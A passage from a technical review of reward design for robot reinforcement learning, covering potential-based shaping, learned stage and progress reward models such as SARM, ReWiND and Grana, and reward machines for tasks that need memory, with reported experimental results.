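The second figure is based on a perfect score from the first step, which no real attempt would have. Even so, holding the object just above the open drawer earns more reward than finishing. A bonus for success would have to be at least 70 points to reverse this, because each point is worth only 0.37 at step 100. The designer could also let the episode run for all 500 steps and keep giving a reward of 1 per step after success, so that finishing early earned the most.

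Rewarding changes in the score removes the robot's incentive to stall before finishing. If the score starts at 0, the robot earns a total of 0.9, before discounting, for raising it to 0.9. It then earns nothing for holding the score there, and gets the last 0.1 only by finishing. Discounting also makes that last reward worth less the longer the robot waits.

When rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, rewarding the plain difference in scores still leaves a small loophole. An agent that raises the score by 0.5 and lowers it again at the next step gains 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.005, because the loss comes later than the gain. Ng and colleagues' formula removes this gain by discounting the new score before subtracting the old one. Raising the score from 0 to 0.5 then gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.495, and lowering it again one step later gives a penalty of 0.5, which is also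 discounted to 0.495.

Under the exact formula, a robot that holds a score of 0.9 loses 0.009 per step. If the final potential is zero, the extra rewards add up to exactly 0 over the episode for both the waiting robot and the one that finishes. The two then differ only in the real reward for success, which is worth about 0.37 at step 100.

### Limits of the guarantee

Ng and colleagues' result is about which policy is optimal. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy, or find it sooner. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on several common algorithms as starting the agent's Q-values at the potential. Shaping therefore gives the agent a first guess at the value of each state, which speeds up learning if the guess is good but slows it if the agent has to unlearn it.

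The ideal potential would be the true value of each state under the best policy. Every state would then have a value of zero under the shaped reward, and the agent would only have to look one step ahead. But the designer would have to solve the task to find those values.

The gain in speed may also be small on a complicated robot. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares ordinary shaping with potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and reports only a marginal improvement in learning speed. However, the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to how large the designer made them, which is a practical advantage because choosing the sizes of several rewards usually takes a lot of trial and error.

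The zero potential at the end has a drawback. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only the goal gives a real reward, all finite attempts that miss it have the same return. A robot that opened the drawer and put the object inside gets the same total as one that never moved. The first robot did receive rewards along the way, but an algorithm that judged attempts only by their totals would learn nothing from them. The paper therefore leaves the final potentials above zero, which gives up the guarantee in return for a stronger effect on learning.

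Even with the guarantee, shaping can reward the wrong individual moves. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the steps of a loop can each earn a positive reward. For example, if the potential is minus the distance to the goal, an agent standing still at a distance of 10 with γ = 0.99 earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−10) + 10, or 0.1, at every step. Over an endless episode, these discounted rewards add up to 10, the same total that every other policy receives. An agent that looks far enough ahead isn't misled, but one that looks only a few steps ahead might stay where it is.

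According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, the potential can change during training without breaking the guarantee, so a system with learned rewards can keep improving its potential as new data comes in. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any extra reward into a potential, which other researchers showed in 2022 can change the best policy. They suggested fading out the extra rewards instead, so that none remain by the end of training.

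### Preferences instead of rewards

The choice between a final goal and intermediate ones also arises in active inference, where a preference distribution p over states takes the place of a reward. The agent uses a model of its environment to predict where a sequence of actions will lead. If q is the predicted distribution over states at some future step, the risk of the sequence at that step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p:

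risk = Σ q(s) · ln [ q(s) / p(s) ]

The agent adds up the risk over the coming steps and favours sequences with a low total. It also favours sequences that should teach it something about its environment, and ones that fit its observations.

A preference distribution can serve as a reward. If the designer makes p(s) proportional to exp(r(s)), where r(s) is the reward for being in state s, then ln p(s) equals r(s) minus a constant. Lowering the risk then means raising the sum of the expected reward and a term that grows with uncertainty about the outcome. Torresan and colleagues conclude that choosing preferences is in effect designing a reward function. In their comparison, soft goals correspond to dense rewards, hard goals to sparse rewards, and goal shaping to reward shaping.

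Torresan and colleagues tested four agents in a 3 × 3 grid without obstacles. Each agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right, which takes two moves right and two moves down. It could see where it was but had to learn what its actions did. Two agents had a different preferred square for each time step, marking out one route to the corner, while the other two had only the corner as a goal. In each pair, one agent had a hard goal and the other had a soft goal that also gave nearby squares some probability. Ten copies of each agent were trained for 200 episodes of five time steps.

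| | Hard goals | Soft goals |
|---|---|---|
| A goal for each step | 100% success from episode 8 onwards | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout |
| Final goal only | At least 60% success in most episodes after a drop near episode 50 | Similar, and marginally better overall |

The step-by-step agents with hard goals found one route and kept to it. Agents given only the final goal made more mistakes, but they eventually discovered all six routes and learned more accurately what their actions did. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if a route were blocked, but didn't test this.

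The agents with only a final goal made mistakes partly because the risk term can favour actions they know little about. Suppose a hard goal gives the corner a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. If the agent is certain of being in the corner, the risk is ln(1/0.92), or 0.08. If it is certain of being in any other square, the risk is ln(1/0.01), or 4.61. If it has no idea where it will be, the risk is only 1.91. Over four moves, the totals are:

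| Sequence of moves | Preferences | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar route to the corner | Final goal only | 13.9 |
| Unfamiliar sequence with an unknown outcome | Final goal only | 7.6 |
| Familiar route to the corner | Matching goal for each step | 0.3 |

The familiar route scores badly because the agent is sure that it won't be in the corner for the first three moves. Torresan and colleagues observed this effect during training, when some failing sequences came to score better than successful ones. The agents still usually succeeded because they judged each possible move by the total probability of all the sequences in which it came next, rather than following the top-ranked sequence, and the successful sequences all began with a move right or down. The same effect also sent the agents into unfamiliar parts of the grid, which helps explain why they learned more about it.

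This test was very small, with nine squares, four moves to the goal and 256 possible sequences, six of which succeeded. The designers also knew a perfect route in advance, so the step-by-step goals gave the agent the solution along with the timing of each move. The experiment shows that such instructions are easy to follow. It provides little evidence about tasks in which a designer knows the stages but not the exact path or how long each stage will take.

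*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (Pazem, Krumm and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach to the conflict between learning about the world and reaching a goal. Its agents use one preference distribution while they learn how the environment works and another when they pursue a goal. The learning stage rewards only accurate predictions. Afterwards, the agents could work out the best policy for reaching any observation the researchers chose as the target. The two test environments were again small. One was a task about responding at the right time, and the other was a grid in which some positions looked the same to the agent.

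Torresan and colleagues note that in larger applications of active inference, researchers commonly take the reward from an existing reinforcement learning environment and treat high rewards as the observations the agent prefers. Whether the agent has intermediate goals then depends on whether the environment's designer wrote a dense or a sparse reward.

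## Do learned stage rewards beat a single measure of progress?

Zhai and colleagues could reward an agent for reaching keys and doors because the game recorded when it did. A robot that relies on cameras has no such record, so researchers train a neural network to compute the reward from video. The network can output a single progress score for the whole task, or it can identify the current stage and then estimate progress within it. Networks that use stages mostly do better in tests on recorded video. It is harder to tell whether robots also learn better behaviour from staged rewards, because many of the comparisons also changed the training labels or the whole network.

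### Why elapsed time is an inconsistent label

In the simplest form of time-based labelling, frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames gets the label t/T. Suppose two people each flatten a T-shirt and then fold it. Flattening takes one person 20 seconds and the other 120, because the second shirt is badly crumpled. Folding then takes each of them 60 seconds.

| Moment | Time label, fast demonstration | Time label, slow demonstration | Stage-based label, both |
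|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt is flat | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Folding is half done | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Shirt is folded | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A network can't match both labels if the same flat shirt is labeled 0.25 in one video and 0.67 in another. The same minute of folding also counts as 0.75 of the total progress in the first video but 0.33 in the second. *SARM* reports that in real T-shirt demonstrations, such labels can put a fully flattened shirt anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

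The last column shows how SARM corrects this. Annotators mark where each stage starts and ends, and a program calculates the average share of time each stage takes. Flattening took 25% of one video and 67% of the other, an average of 46%, so the end of flattening is labeled 0.46 in both. Within a stage, the label still rises with elapsed time, so a demonstrator who fumbles with the shirt for a minute during flattening appears to make steady progress.

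### ReWiND: progress without stages

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces the main progress reward without stages. Its network receives the video so far and a written instruction, and learns to predict t/T, the fraction of the full video that has elapsed. If the instruction belongs to a different task, the target is 0.

A network trained only on successful demonstrations has no examples of failure, so it may simply raise its score as time passes. ReWiND creates artificial failures by playing part of a video backwards. For example, it might take the first 60 frames of a 100-frame video of a robot lifting a cup, then add the preceding 20 frames in reverse. The cup appears to go back down, and the progress labels rise to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40.

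Zhang and colleagues tested this on failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 new simulated tasks. The rank correlation between ReWiND's scores and the correct order was 0.82, but fell to 0.56 without the rewound videos. The network receives position information only for the first frame. When it received the position of every frame, the correlation fell to 0.71, probably because it could then estimate progress by counting frames.

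For policy learning, ReWiND started with five demonstrations of each of 20 Meta-World tasks and a large public collection of robot videos. After 100,000 steps of practice on eight new tasks, the robots succeeded 79% of the time with ReWiND's reward, about 40% with the best competing reward and almost never with a sparse reward. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice on each of five tasks raised the average success rate from 12% to 68%.

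These tasks were mostly short, and a person confirmed each success so that the robot could receive a bonus. ReWiND also gives the robot its current score as a reward at every step, which can encourage it to wait just before finishing the task.

### SARM: first the stage, then the progress

Three earlier systems learned rewards for separate stages. DrS (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) trains a classifier for each stage and needs the simulator's exact state to determine which stage the robot is in. REDS (Kim and colleagues, 2025) works from video but needs demonstrations already divided into described stages. It identifies the current stage by comparing the image with the descriptions, a method that *SARM* calls unreliable when the descriptions are similar. DEMO3 (Escoriza, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) needs a few demonstrations and a signal from the environment when a stage is complete.

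SARM needs the stage boundaries only for training. One network looks at recent images and the robot's joint positions and estimates the probability of each stage. A second network receives the most likely stage and estimates the progress within it, from 0 to 1. The overall score is

score = (share of the task before this stage) + (share of this stage) × (progress within it)

In one of the T-shirt datasets, the stages before folding take up 35% of the time on average and folding takes 55%. A half-folded shirt therefore scores 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.63.

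The networks learned from 700 annotated demonstrations, 500 divided into five stages and 200 into eight. SARM's scores correctly classified 35 of 36 real folding attempts as successes, partial successes or failures, while ReWiND's classified 27 correctly. The gap was smaller on a shorter task, unloading dishes from a rack, with 30 correct for SARM and 28 for ReWiND.

*SARM* then used the scores to improve behaviour cloning. For each moment in a demonstration, the method measures how much the score rises over the next 25 actions. Actions followed by a large rise get full weight in training, those followed by a small rise get less, and those followed by a fall get none. All the policies in the table below started from the same pretrained robot policy, and each cell shows successes out of 12 trials on a real robot.

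| Training method | Shirt starts flat | Shirt starts crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours of demonstrations, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| Only demonstrations under 2 minutes (20 hours) | 7 | 0 |
| All demonstrations, weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All demonstrations, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

The policies in the last two rows share the same demonstrations, weighting rule and number of training steps, and differ only in their reward model. But SARM differs from ReWiND in both its labels and its stage prediction, and no test separated the effects of these two changes. Training a single progress network on SARM's labels would have done so. There were also so few trials that, if the two policies were equally good, a gap at least as large as 8 to 3 would occur about one time in ten.

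Time-based labels are especially poorly suited to this use of the reward. A network that reproduced them perfectly would predict the same increase in progress at every moment of a demonstration, so the weights could only favour short demonstrations over long ones. This fits the result for flat shirts, where weighting by ReWiND did about as well as discarding all demonstrations over two minutes.

### SARM2: one model for many tasks

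SARM needs new annotations and a new stage network for every task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) replaces the task-specific stages with 21 types of action that recur across tasks, such as picking, folding, sweeping and pressing. A stage network learns to recognise these from 66 hours of video clips. The type of action doesn't directly show how much of the task is done, since a robot clearing a table repeats the same picking action for each plate.

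A second network estimates overall progress. It contains ten small networks, called experts, and uses two of them at each step. Each group of similar actions has its own selector, called a gate, that chooses the experts. The training label is the negative fraction of time remaining, −(T − t)/T, which equals t/T − 1. SARM2 therefore returns to labels based on elapsed time, which are inconsistent between fast and slow demonstrations.

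Its ablations therefore test the effect of stage information without also changing the labels as SARM does. Chen and colleagues trained each version on the same ten tasks, then measured its squared error on new demonstrations and how many of 36 real attempts it sorted correctly.

| Reward model | Error | Folding shorts | Cleaning a whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.036 | 21 | 22 |
| Experts with one gate, no stage estimate | 0.034 | 28 | 28 |
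| Experts with one gate and a stage estimate | 0.026 | 29 | 24 |
| Full SARM2, with gates chosen by stage | 0.020 | 33 | 30 |

Adding the stage estimate reduced the error by about a quarter, but it barely improved the sorting of attempts at folding shorts and worsened the sorting of whiteboard attempts. Results on real attempts clearly improved only when the stage also determined which experts the network used.

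Chen and colleagues also let robots improve through practice. The robot made about 100 attempts per round, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted a small correction to the robot's existing policy. People annotated one early batch of attempts to adapt the reward model. All the robots started from the same policy, and the results after three rounds were:

| Source of reward | Shorts, flat | Shorts, crumpled | Whiteboard |
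|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| Success or failure only | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Robometer, a general progress model | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
| SARM2 | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

This is good evidence that an accurate dense reward helps on a task lasting several minutes. It is weaker evidence for stages, because Robometer differs from SARM2 in size, earlier training and method of adaptation, and no robot practised with a version of SARM2 that lacked the stage estimate.

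### STDR: a reward for the stage and for progress inside it

Stage-Transition Dense Reward (STDR) trains robots from scratch. Its designers, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, gave a vision-language model 30 expert videos of each task and had it divide them into K stages. A network then learned to recognise the stage, and another learned to estimate the progress p within it, using rewound video as in ReWiND. At each step before success, the robot receives

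reward = k/K + p/K

where k is the number of completed stages. With four stages, a robot halfway through the third receives 2/4 + 0.5/4, or 0.625. Success pays 1. Progress within a stage can add at most 1/K, so it can't outweigh the completion of a stage.

A robot that practises with this reward may discover views that the networks misjudge. STDR has three safeguards against this:

- If a network trained mainly on expert views can't reconstruct the recent images accurately, STDR resets the stage to the first one.
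- If the current view differs from the expert videos, STDR relies more on the progress label of the most similar expert frame. If the difference is very large, it sets p to 0.
- In tasks that involve grasping, the stage can't advance beyond the grasp until a small network detects a secure hold.

Yang and colleagues removed the grasp check in two tasks, pick-and-place and pushing a coffee mug. The reward then advanced to the next stage before the robot had a secure grip. Robots learned to move to the target with an empty gripper, or dropped the object on the way. A stage detector that responds to position can therefore reward a robot that only appears to have finished a stage. This risk is greater in STDR than in SARM's weighted cloning, where the policy imitates recorded actions and doesn't search for ways to raise the score.

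In 14 simulated tasks, STDR did better than rewards from VIP and LIV, the goal-distance encoders described earlier. All the agents trained with PPO, with four runs per task. On three tasks from the ManiSkill simulator, the best saved policies had these success rates:

| Reward | Pull cube | Push cube | Pick up cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| VIP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LIV | 5.1% | 3.4% | 0% |
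| STDR | 95.9% | 94.3% | 63.2% |
| Hand-written dense reward | 95.5% | 93.1% | 96.1% |

STDR matched the hand-written reward for pulling and pushing but did much worse for picking up. The baselines didn't include ReWiND or SARM, so these results don't show whether stages improve on a good progress model.

The ablations test this more directly. Yang and colleagues compared the full reward, k/K alone, and a single progress score for the whole task by training agents to open a window and press a button. Each version had four training runs.

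With only the stage term, agents learned much more slowly and results varied widely between runs, as we would expect from the earlier argument about gaps between rewards, although the agents eventually opened the window at a high rate. With only the progress score, the final success rate was lower than with the full reward. The progress score therefore seems to make learning faster and steadier, while the stage term seems to improve the final success rate.

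This is a direct test of stages in a reward, with the task and learning algorithm held fixed, but the tasks are a poor match for the question. Opening a window and pressing a button are short tasks, and neither requires a robot to finish with one object before starting on another. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures of the progress-only agents to difficulty keeping the steps in order, which these tasks hardly test. Removing the stage network probably also disabled the first safeguard, which works by resetting the stage. STDR has not yet been used to train a policy on a real robot, though on real videos its rewards rose during successes and stayed low during failures.

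### Separating the labels from the stages

*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the experiments that SARM lacked. Its reward model, also called Grana, is a vision-language model that receives a list of stage descriptions, selects the first unfinished stage and estimates progress within it. If a nine-stage assembly task has six stages complete and the seventh half done, the score is 6.5/9.

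Annotators mark the stage boundaries and any periods when the robot performs badly or loses progress. The progress score then rises more slowly while the robot is performing badly. If the robot drops a screw while inserting it, the score falls to 6/9, the credit for the first six stages. In SARM's labels, progress within a stage depended only on time, a weakness that these labels fix.

Cao and colleagues trained the same network, Robometer, which has no built-in stages, on either its original labels or the new ones. They then tested how often it gave the higher score to the better of two moments from the same stage in different attempts, where guessing would be right half the time. The new labels raised its accuracy from 63.9% to 83.8% on a model aeroplane and from 76.0% to 87.0% on a model car. Some gain is unsurprising, because the new labels contain information about the quality of the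 work, which is what the test measures. Even so, a model can benefit from information about stages without predicting them.

Another experiment compared two ways for the network to calculate its score. Both versions started from the same vision-language model and used the same number of labelled attempts. One predicted progress through the whole aeroplane task directly, while the other selected a stage and added the progress within it. The errors below are in stages, out of nine.

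| Labelled attempts | Direct prediction | Stage plus progress | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.462 | 0.382 | 17.3% |
| 100 | 0.359 | 0.311 | 13.4% |

This is the cleanest evidence that predicting the stage makes a progress score more accurate on a long task, though the gain is moderate. Giving the version that predicts progress directly 100 labelled attempts instead of 15 helped it more than adding stages did.

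Policies trained with Grana's scores also succeeded more often. With the same starting policy and recordings, weighted cloning with Grana's scores succeeded in 58% of trials on both assembly tasks, compared with 42% for equal weights. With SARM2's scores, it succeeded in 33% on the aeroplane and 42% on the car. Each figure comes from only 12 trials, so 58% and 42% are 7 and 5 successes. No policy was trained with the direct version of Grana, so it is unclear whether a 13% to 17% reduction in error would change a robot's behaviour.

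### When the predicted stage is wrong

A stage-based score can be far off if the model picks the wrong stage. Suppose a task is halfway through the seventh of nine stages, so the true score is 6.5/9. If the model picks the eighth stage and estimates that it is half done, the score is 7.5/9. Grana's training reduces this error by teaching the model to estimate progress as 0 for a stage that hasn't started and 1 for a stage that is already complete. Picking the eighth stage then gives 7/9, and picking the sixth gives 6/9. The score is still far off if the model picks a more distant stage, such as the third, which would give 3/9.

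Cao and colleagues measured this on the ten-stage car task, with no training on that task. Grana chose the right stage 69% of the time, and its average error was 1.38 stages. When GPT-6 chose the stage instead, with 87% accuracy, and Grana still estimated the progress within it, the average error fell to 0.49 stages. Most of the original error therefore came from choosing the wrong stage.

However, GPT-6 is too slow and expensive to use as a regular judge. When it judged both the stage and the progress, each score took about 42 seconds and each attempt cost about $38. Grana alone took 0.16 seconds per score. After learning from 15 labelled attempts at the car task, it chose the right stage 95% of the time, and its error was 0.39 stages.

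In a trial with 12 annotators, marking stage boundaries took 1.1 minutes per minute of video, marking both boundaries and poor performance took 1.5, and assigning progress scores by hand took 2.6. Marking both boundaries and poor performance would therefore take an hour and a half for 15 four-minute recordings and ten hours for 100. Time-based labels need no annotation. STDR avoids the manual work by using a vision-language model, but its boundaries may be inaccurate.

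### General reward models without stages

A model trained on enough varied data might not need stages. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model on more than a million videos of robots and humans, covering 21 types of body. The model learns to predict t/T for successful demonstrations and to pick the better of two videos. Robometer generates these comparisons automatically, for example by pairing a success with a failure, so failed attempts need no progress labels.

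On new robots and scenes, adding comparisons to progress prediction raised the rank correlation between Robometer's scores and the true quality of attempts from 0.31 to 0.54. Including failed attempts in the comparisons raised it to 0.64. Better training data can therefore fix some of the problems of a time-based score without any stages.

On a real robot, practice with Robometer's reward raised success on a single-stage task from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less. With RoboReward, another general model, which scores progress from 1 to 5, success reached 55%. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the top score for unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object.

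In another experiment, on a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while success with RoboReward stayed at 20%. A vision-language model divided the task into two instructions, and Robometer's success detector triggered the switch from the first to the second. So although the reward model needed no stage labels for training, the robot still practised in stages, and the experiment did not test a single undivided instruction.

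When Grana's developers adapted several models to five assembly tasks, Robometer held up well against the stage-based models. Each model learned from 15 labelled attempts per task, and the errors are again in stages:

| Task | Maximum stages | SARM | SARM2 | Robometer | Grana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 3 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Fire engine | 9 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Aeroplane | 9 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
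| Red car | 10 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Pupgo car | 18 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Robometer beat SARM on all five tasks and roughly matched or beat SARM2. With 100 labelled attempts on the aeroplane and red car tasks, SARM caught up with Robometer and SARM2 moved slightly ahead. Broad earlier training seems to make up for the lack of stages when labels are scarce. Grana, which had both broad earlier training and stages, had the lowest error throughout.

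These results conflict with SARM2's own tests, where a fine-tuned Robometer had about twice SARM2's error. The two evaluations used different labels, tasks and adaptation methods. In both, as in the other comparisons here, the researchers' own model did best.

The strongest policy results against SARM come from Gu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressFlip*. They compared reward models on four simulated and two real tasks, using the same policy, recordings and weighting rule within each task. Two of the rivals, TimeRewarder and STEAM, predict how far apart two frames are in time, with a negative answer if the robot has gone backwards. Success rates were:

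| Reward model | Four simulated tasks, average | Whiskey sour (17 stages) | Clearing a table (21 stages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeRewarder | 53.5% | 23.3% | 43.3% |
| SARM | 56.0% | 30.0% | 46.7% |
| STEAM | 58.0% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| ProgressFlip | 64.5% | 76.7% | 90.0% |

STEAM was only slightly better than SARM in simulation but far better on the two real tasks, which have the most stages. Predicting the stage therefore does not guarantee a better policy on a long task. Stages still affected every row, because the weighting rule gave extra weight to stages where the robot often failed.

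ProgressFlip also relies on stages during training. It learns from recordings in which a person takes over when the robot gets into trouble. The part of the stage before the takeover counts as negative progress, and the part after it counts as recovery. The model compares only frames from the same stage. When Gu and colleagues removed the division into stages, the probability that the model's score dropped during a failure in the whiskey task fell from 99.4% to 48.5%, and training failed to converge on the table-clearing task. They measured how well this version detected failures but did not train a policy with it.

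## What if the stages must happen in a certain order?

Suppose a robot has just closed the drawer and the object is no longer on the table. The object may be in the drawer, or it may have rolled onto the floor, out of the camera's view. The final image is the same in both cases, so a reward that depends only on the current image must give them the same score, however much data the designer trains it on.

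Memory solves this problem because the earlier frames show whether the object went in. A sensor inside the drawer would also work, but not if the task is to check inside the drawer and close it again, because only the history shows whether the robot looked.

### Tasks that no reward on the present state can express

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

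One of their examples has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. Suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Its return is then the sum of what it earns in the first state and what it earns in the second. If V(1,2) is the return from taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, then

V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2)

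because both sides add up the same four amounts. The designer wants both returns on the left to be higher than both returns on the right, which is impossible if the sums are equal. If the state also included the agent's previous action, the designer could simply reward it for switching.

Another example is a grid in which the agent may choose any of four directions but must always move in the same one. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

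Such tasks are not rare in small environments. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of these sets could not be expressed by any reward. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) later derived the exact conditions under which a reward can express three other classes of task, including those that involve several objectives or an attitude to risk.

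Unlike these impossible cases, the ordinary drawer task can use a Markov reward if the state includes the object's position. The reward is 1 when the object is inside and the drawer is closed, and the only difficulty comes from what the camera can't see. Checking inside the drawer and then closing it is harder. A policy that sees only the drawer can't do this, because if it opens a closed drawer at the start, it will also reopen the drawer after closing it. Both the policy and the reward need a memory.

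### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small memory that records only what matters for the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it by:

- a finite set of machine states, including a starting state and any states that end the task
- a list of events, such as "drawer open"
- a rule that gives the next machine state, based on the current one and the events that have just occurred
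- a rule that gives the reward.

A separate program, called the labelling function, detects the events. In one example, an agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. Reaching the office earns 1 point if the agent has already collected the coffee, and 0 otherwise.

The drawer task needs four machine states:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
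|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: drawer closed, object outside | Drawer opens | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁: drawer open, object outside | Object goes in | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁: drawer open, object outside | Drawer closes | u₀ | 0 |
| u₂: drawer open, object inside | Object comes out | u₁ | 0 |
| u₂: drawer open, object inside | Drawer closes | Finished | 1 |

Closing the drawer earns nothing in u₁ and 1 point in u₂. The reward therefore depends on the history as well as the current view s, and the machine state u records the part of the history that matters. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that if each state is defined as the pair (s, u), the task is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so standard algorithms apply. The policy has to receive u as well as s so that it can act differently in two situations that look the same.

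The machine above gives points only for success, but the designer could add points for the earlier transitions or use the machine states to define a shaping potential. The agent can also learn more from each attempt, because the program can calculate what the same movement would have earned in every other machine state. For example, if the robot closes an empty drawer, it can still learn that this movement would have earned 1 point in u₂.

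A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can't keep a count that has no upper limit. But it can require exactly three button presses by using a separate state for each press.

### Reward machines for robots with cameras

In *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2021), Camacho, Varley and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated arm that used an overhead image to choose where to pick up or place a block. They built the reward machine from demonstrations, using hand-coded detectors for events such as holding a block. Its reward was a shaping term with potential γᵈ, where d is the number of machine transitions left and γ was 0.7. With two transitions left, a correct move earned 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.49 = 0, while a move that changed nothing earned 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.49, or about −0.15.

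One task was to stack two identical red blocks. The robot should pick up a block when both are on the table and, once it has one in the gripper, place it on the other. An agent that received the shaped reward but not the machine state often confused these situations. In one episode with both blocks on the table, it valued picking and placing almost equally, at −0.073 and −0.090. The agent that also received the machine state valued them at −0.021 and −0.152.

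The image already contained the necessary information, since the robot could have counted the blocks. When Camacho and colleagues made the blocks change colour whenever the gripper held one, the agent without the machine state learned equally well. So the machine state helped by making a hard-to-notice fact obvious. On a longer task, placing three blocks in their slots, the agent needed 2,000 training steps with both the machine state and the shaped reward, and 10,000 with the shaped reward alone. With the machine state and a sparse reward, it didn't learn a good policy. None of these tasks required memory, so the experiment does not show whether the method can deal with an empty drawer.

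More recently, researchers have tried to avoid writing the machine and its detectors by hand. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, learn both from demonstration videos. In *ARM-FM* (2025), a large pretrained model writes the machine from a task description, and the policy receives a representation of each machine state's written description.

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) also uses a vision-language model to detect the events. Because the model makes mistakes, the system keeps a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. It also uses physical constraints. For example, if a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, one mistaken report of an open drawer can't move the machine straight to success.

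They trained policies on recorded data from a simulated robot, with these success rates:

| Task | Best method without a machine | Machine, trusting every label | Machine with probabilities | Machine with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 73% | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 10% | 16% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 6% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 2% | 53% | 73% | 72% |

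The machine made a large difference on three of the tasks, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The methods without a machine queried the vision-language model about the whole task, whereas RM-VLM queried it about one event at a time and also gave the policy the machine's state. Experts wrote the machines for these training runs, although in a separate test a language model produced an equivalent machine in 114 of 120 attempts. The result was weakest for closing and locking, the only task that required the model to recognise a closed drawer and window.

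In a smaller test that isolates memory better, an agent had to reach a triangle and then a circle on a grid. A vision-language model scored progress from shuffled images that didn't show whether the agent had already reached the triangle. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the true order of the images was 0.54. It rose to 0.99 when Parac and colleagues split each attempt at the moment the agent reached the triangle and had the model score the two parts separately.

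A system that tracks stages can fail badly if it moves on too early. *RoboStep* reports a test that added artificial errors to the check for whether a stage is complete. Without these errors, the policies succeeded 94.0% of the time. Success fell to 66.0% when the check wrongly rejected 30% of completed stages, and to 21.8% when it wrongly accepted 30% of unfinished ones. The robot can try again after a wrong rejection, but a wrong acceptance gives it a bonus for unfinished work and switches both its reward and its policy to the next stage. In the drawer task, if the check falsely reported that the object was inside, the robot would earn the full reward for closing an empty drawer.

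### Following a demonstration in order

A reward can also enforce an order without named events, by comparing the robot's video with a demonstration. But *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that optimal transport, a common way of matching frames, ignores order. In one example, an agent that visits the right places in reverse gets the same total reward as one that visits them in the correct order.

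Their method, ORCA, treats each frame of the demonstration as a subgoal. It calculates how well the robot has covered the first j frames in order by time t:

C(t, j) = the larger of C(t − 1, j) and C(t, j − 1) · P(t, j)

P(t, j) is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the robot's current view matches frame j. The reward is the coverage of all frames but the last, multiplied by the current match with the last one. Suppose the demonstration has three frames, showing the drawer open, the object inside and the drawer closed. A robot that matches all three perfectly and in order earns 1 at the end, while one that matches the first and third perfectly but whose best match with the second is only 0.2 earns 1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

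Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten Meta-World tasks, using demonstrations in which most of the movement was five to ten times too fast. Agents trained with ORCA averaged 0.50, where 1 is the expert's score, compared with 0.11 for the best frame-matching method. The score counts time spent in a successful state, so agents that succeed sooner score higher.

Partial credit can still let an agent skip a stage. In one task, the robot had to grasp a stick and use it to push a bottle. When trained with ORCA from the start, it went straight to the bottle without the stick. Its arm passed close enough to the stick to partially match the earlier frames, and it could make up the lost reward on the later ones. The problem was fixed by training first with a reward that made the robot spend equal time on every part of the demonstration.

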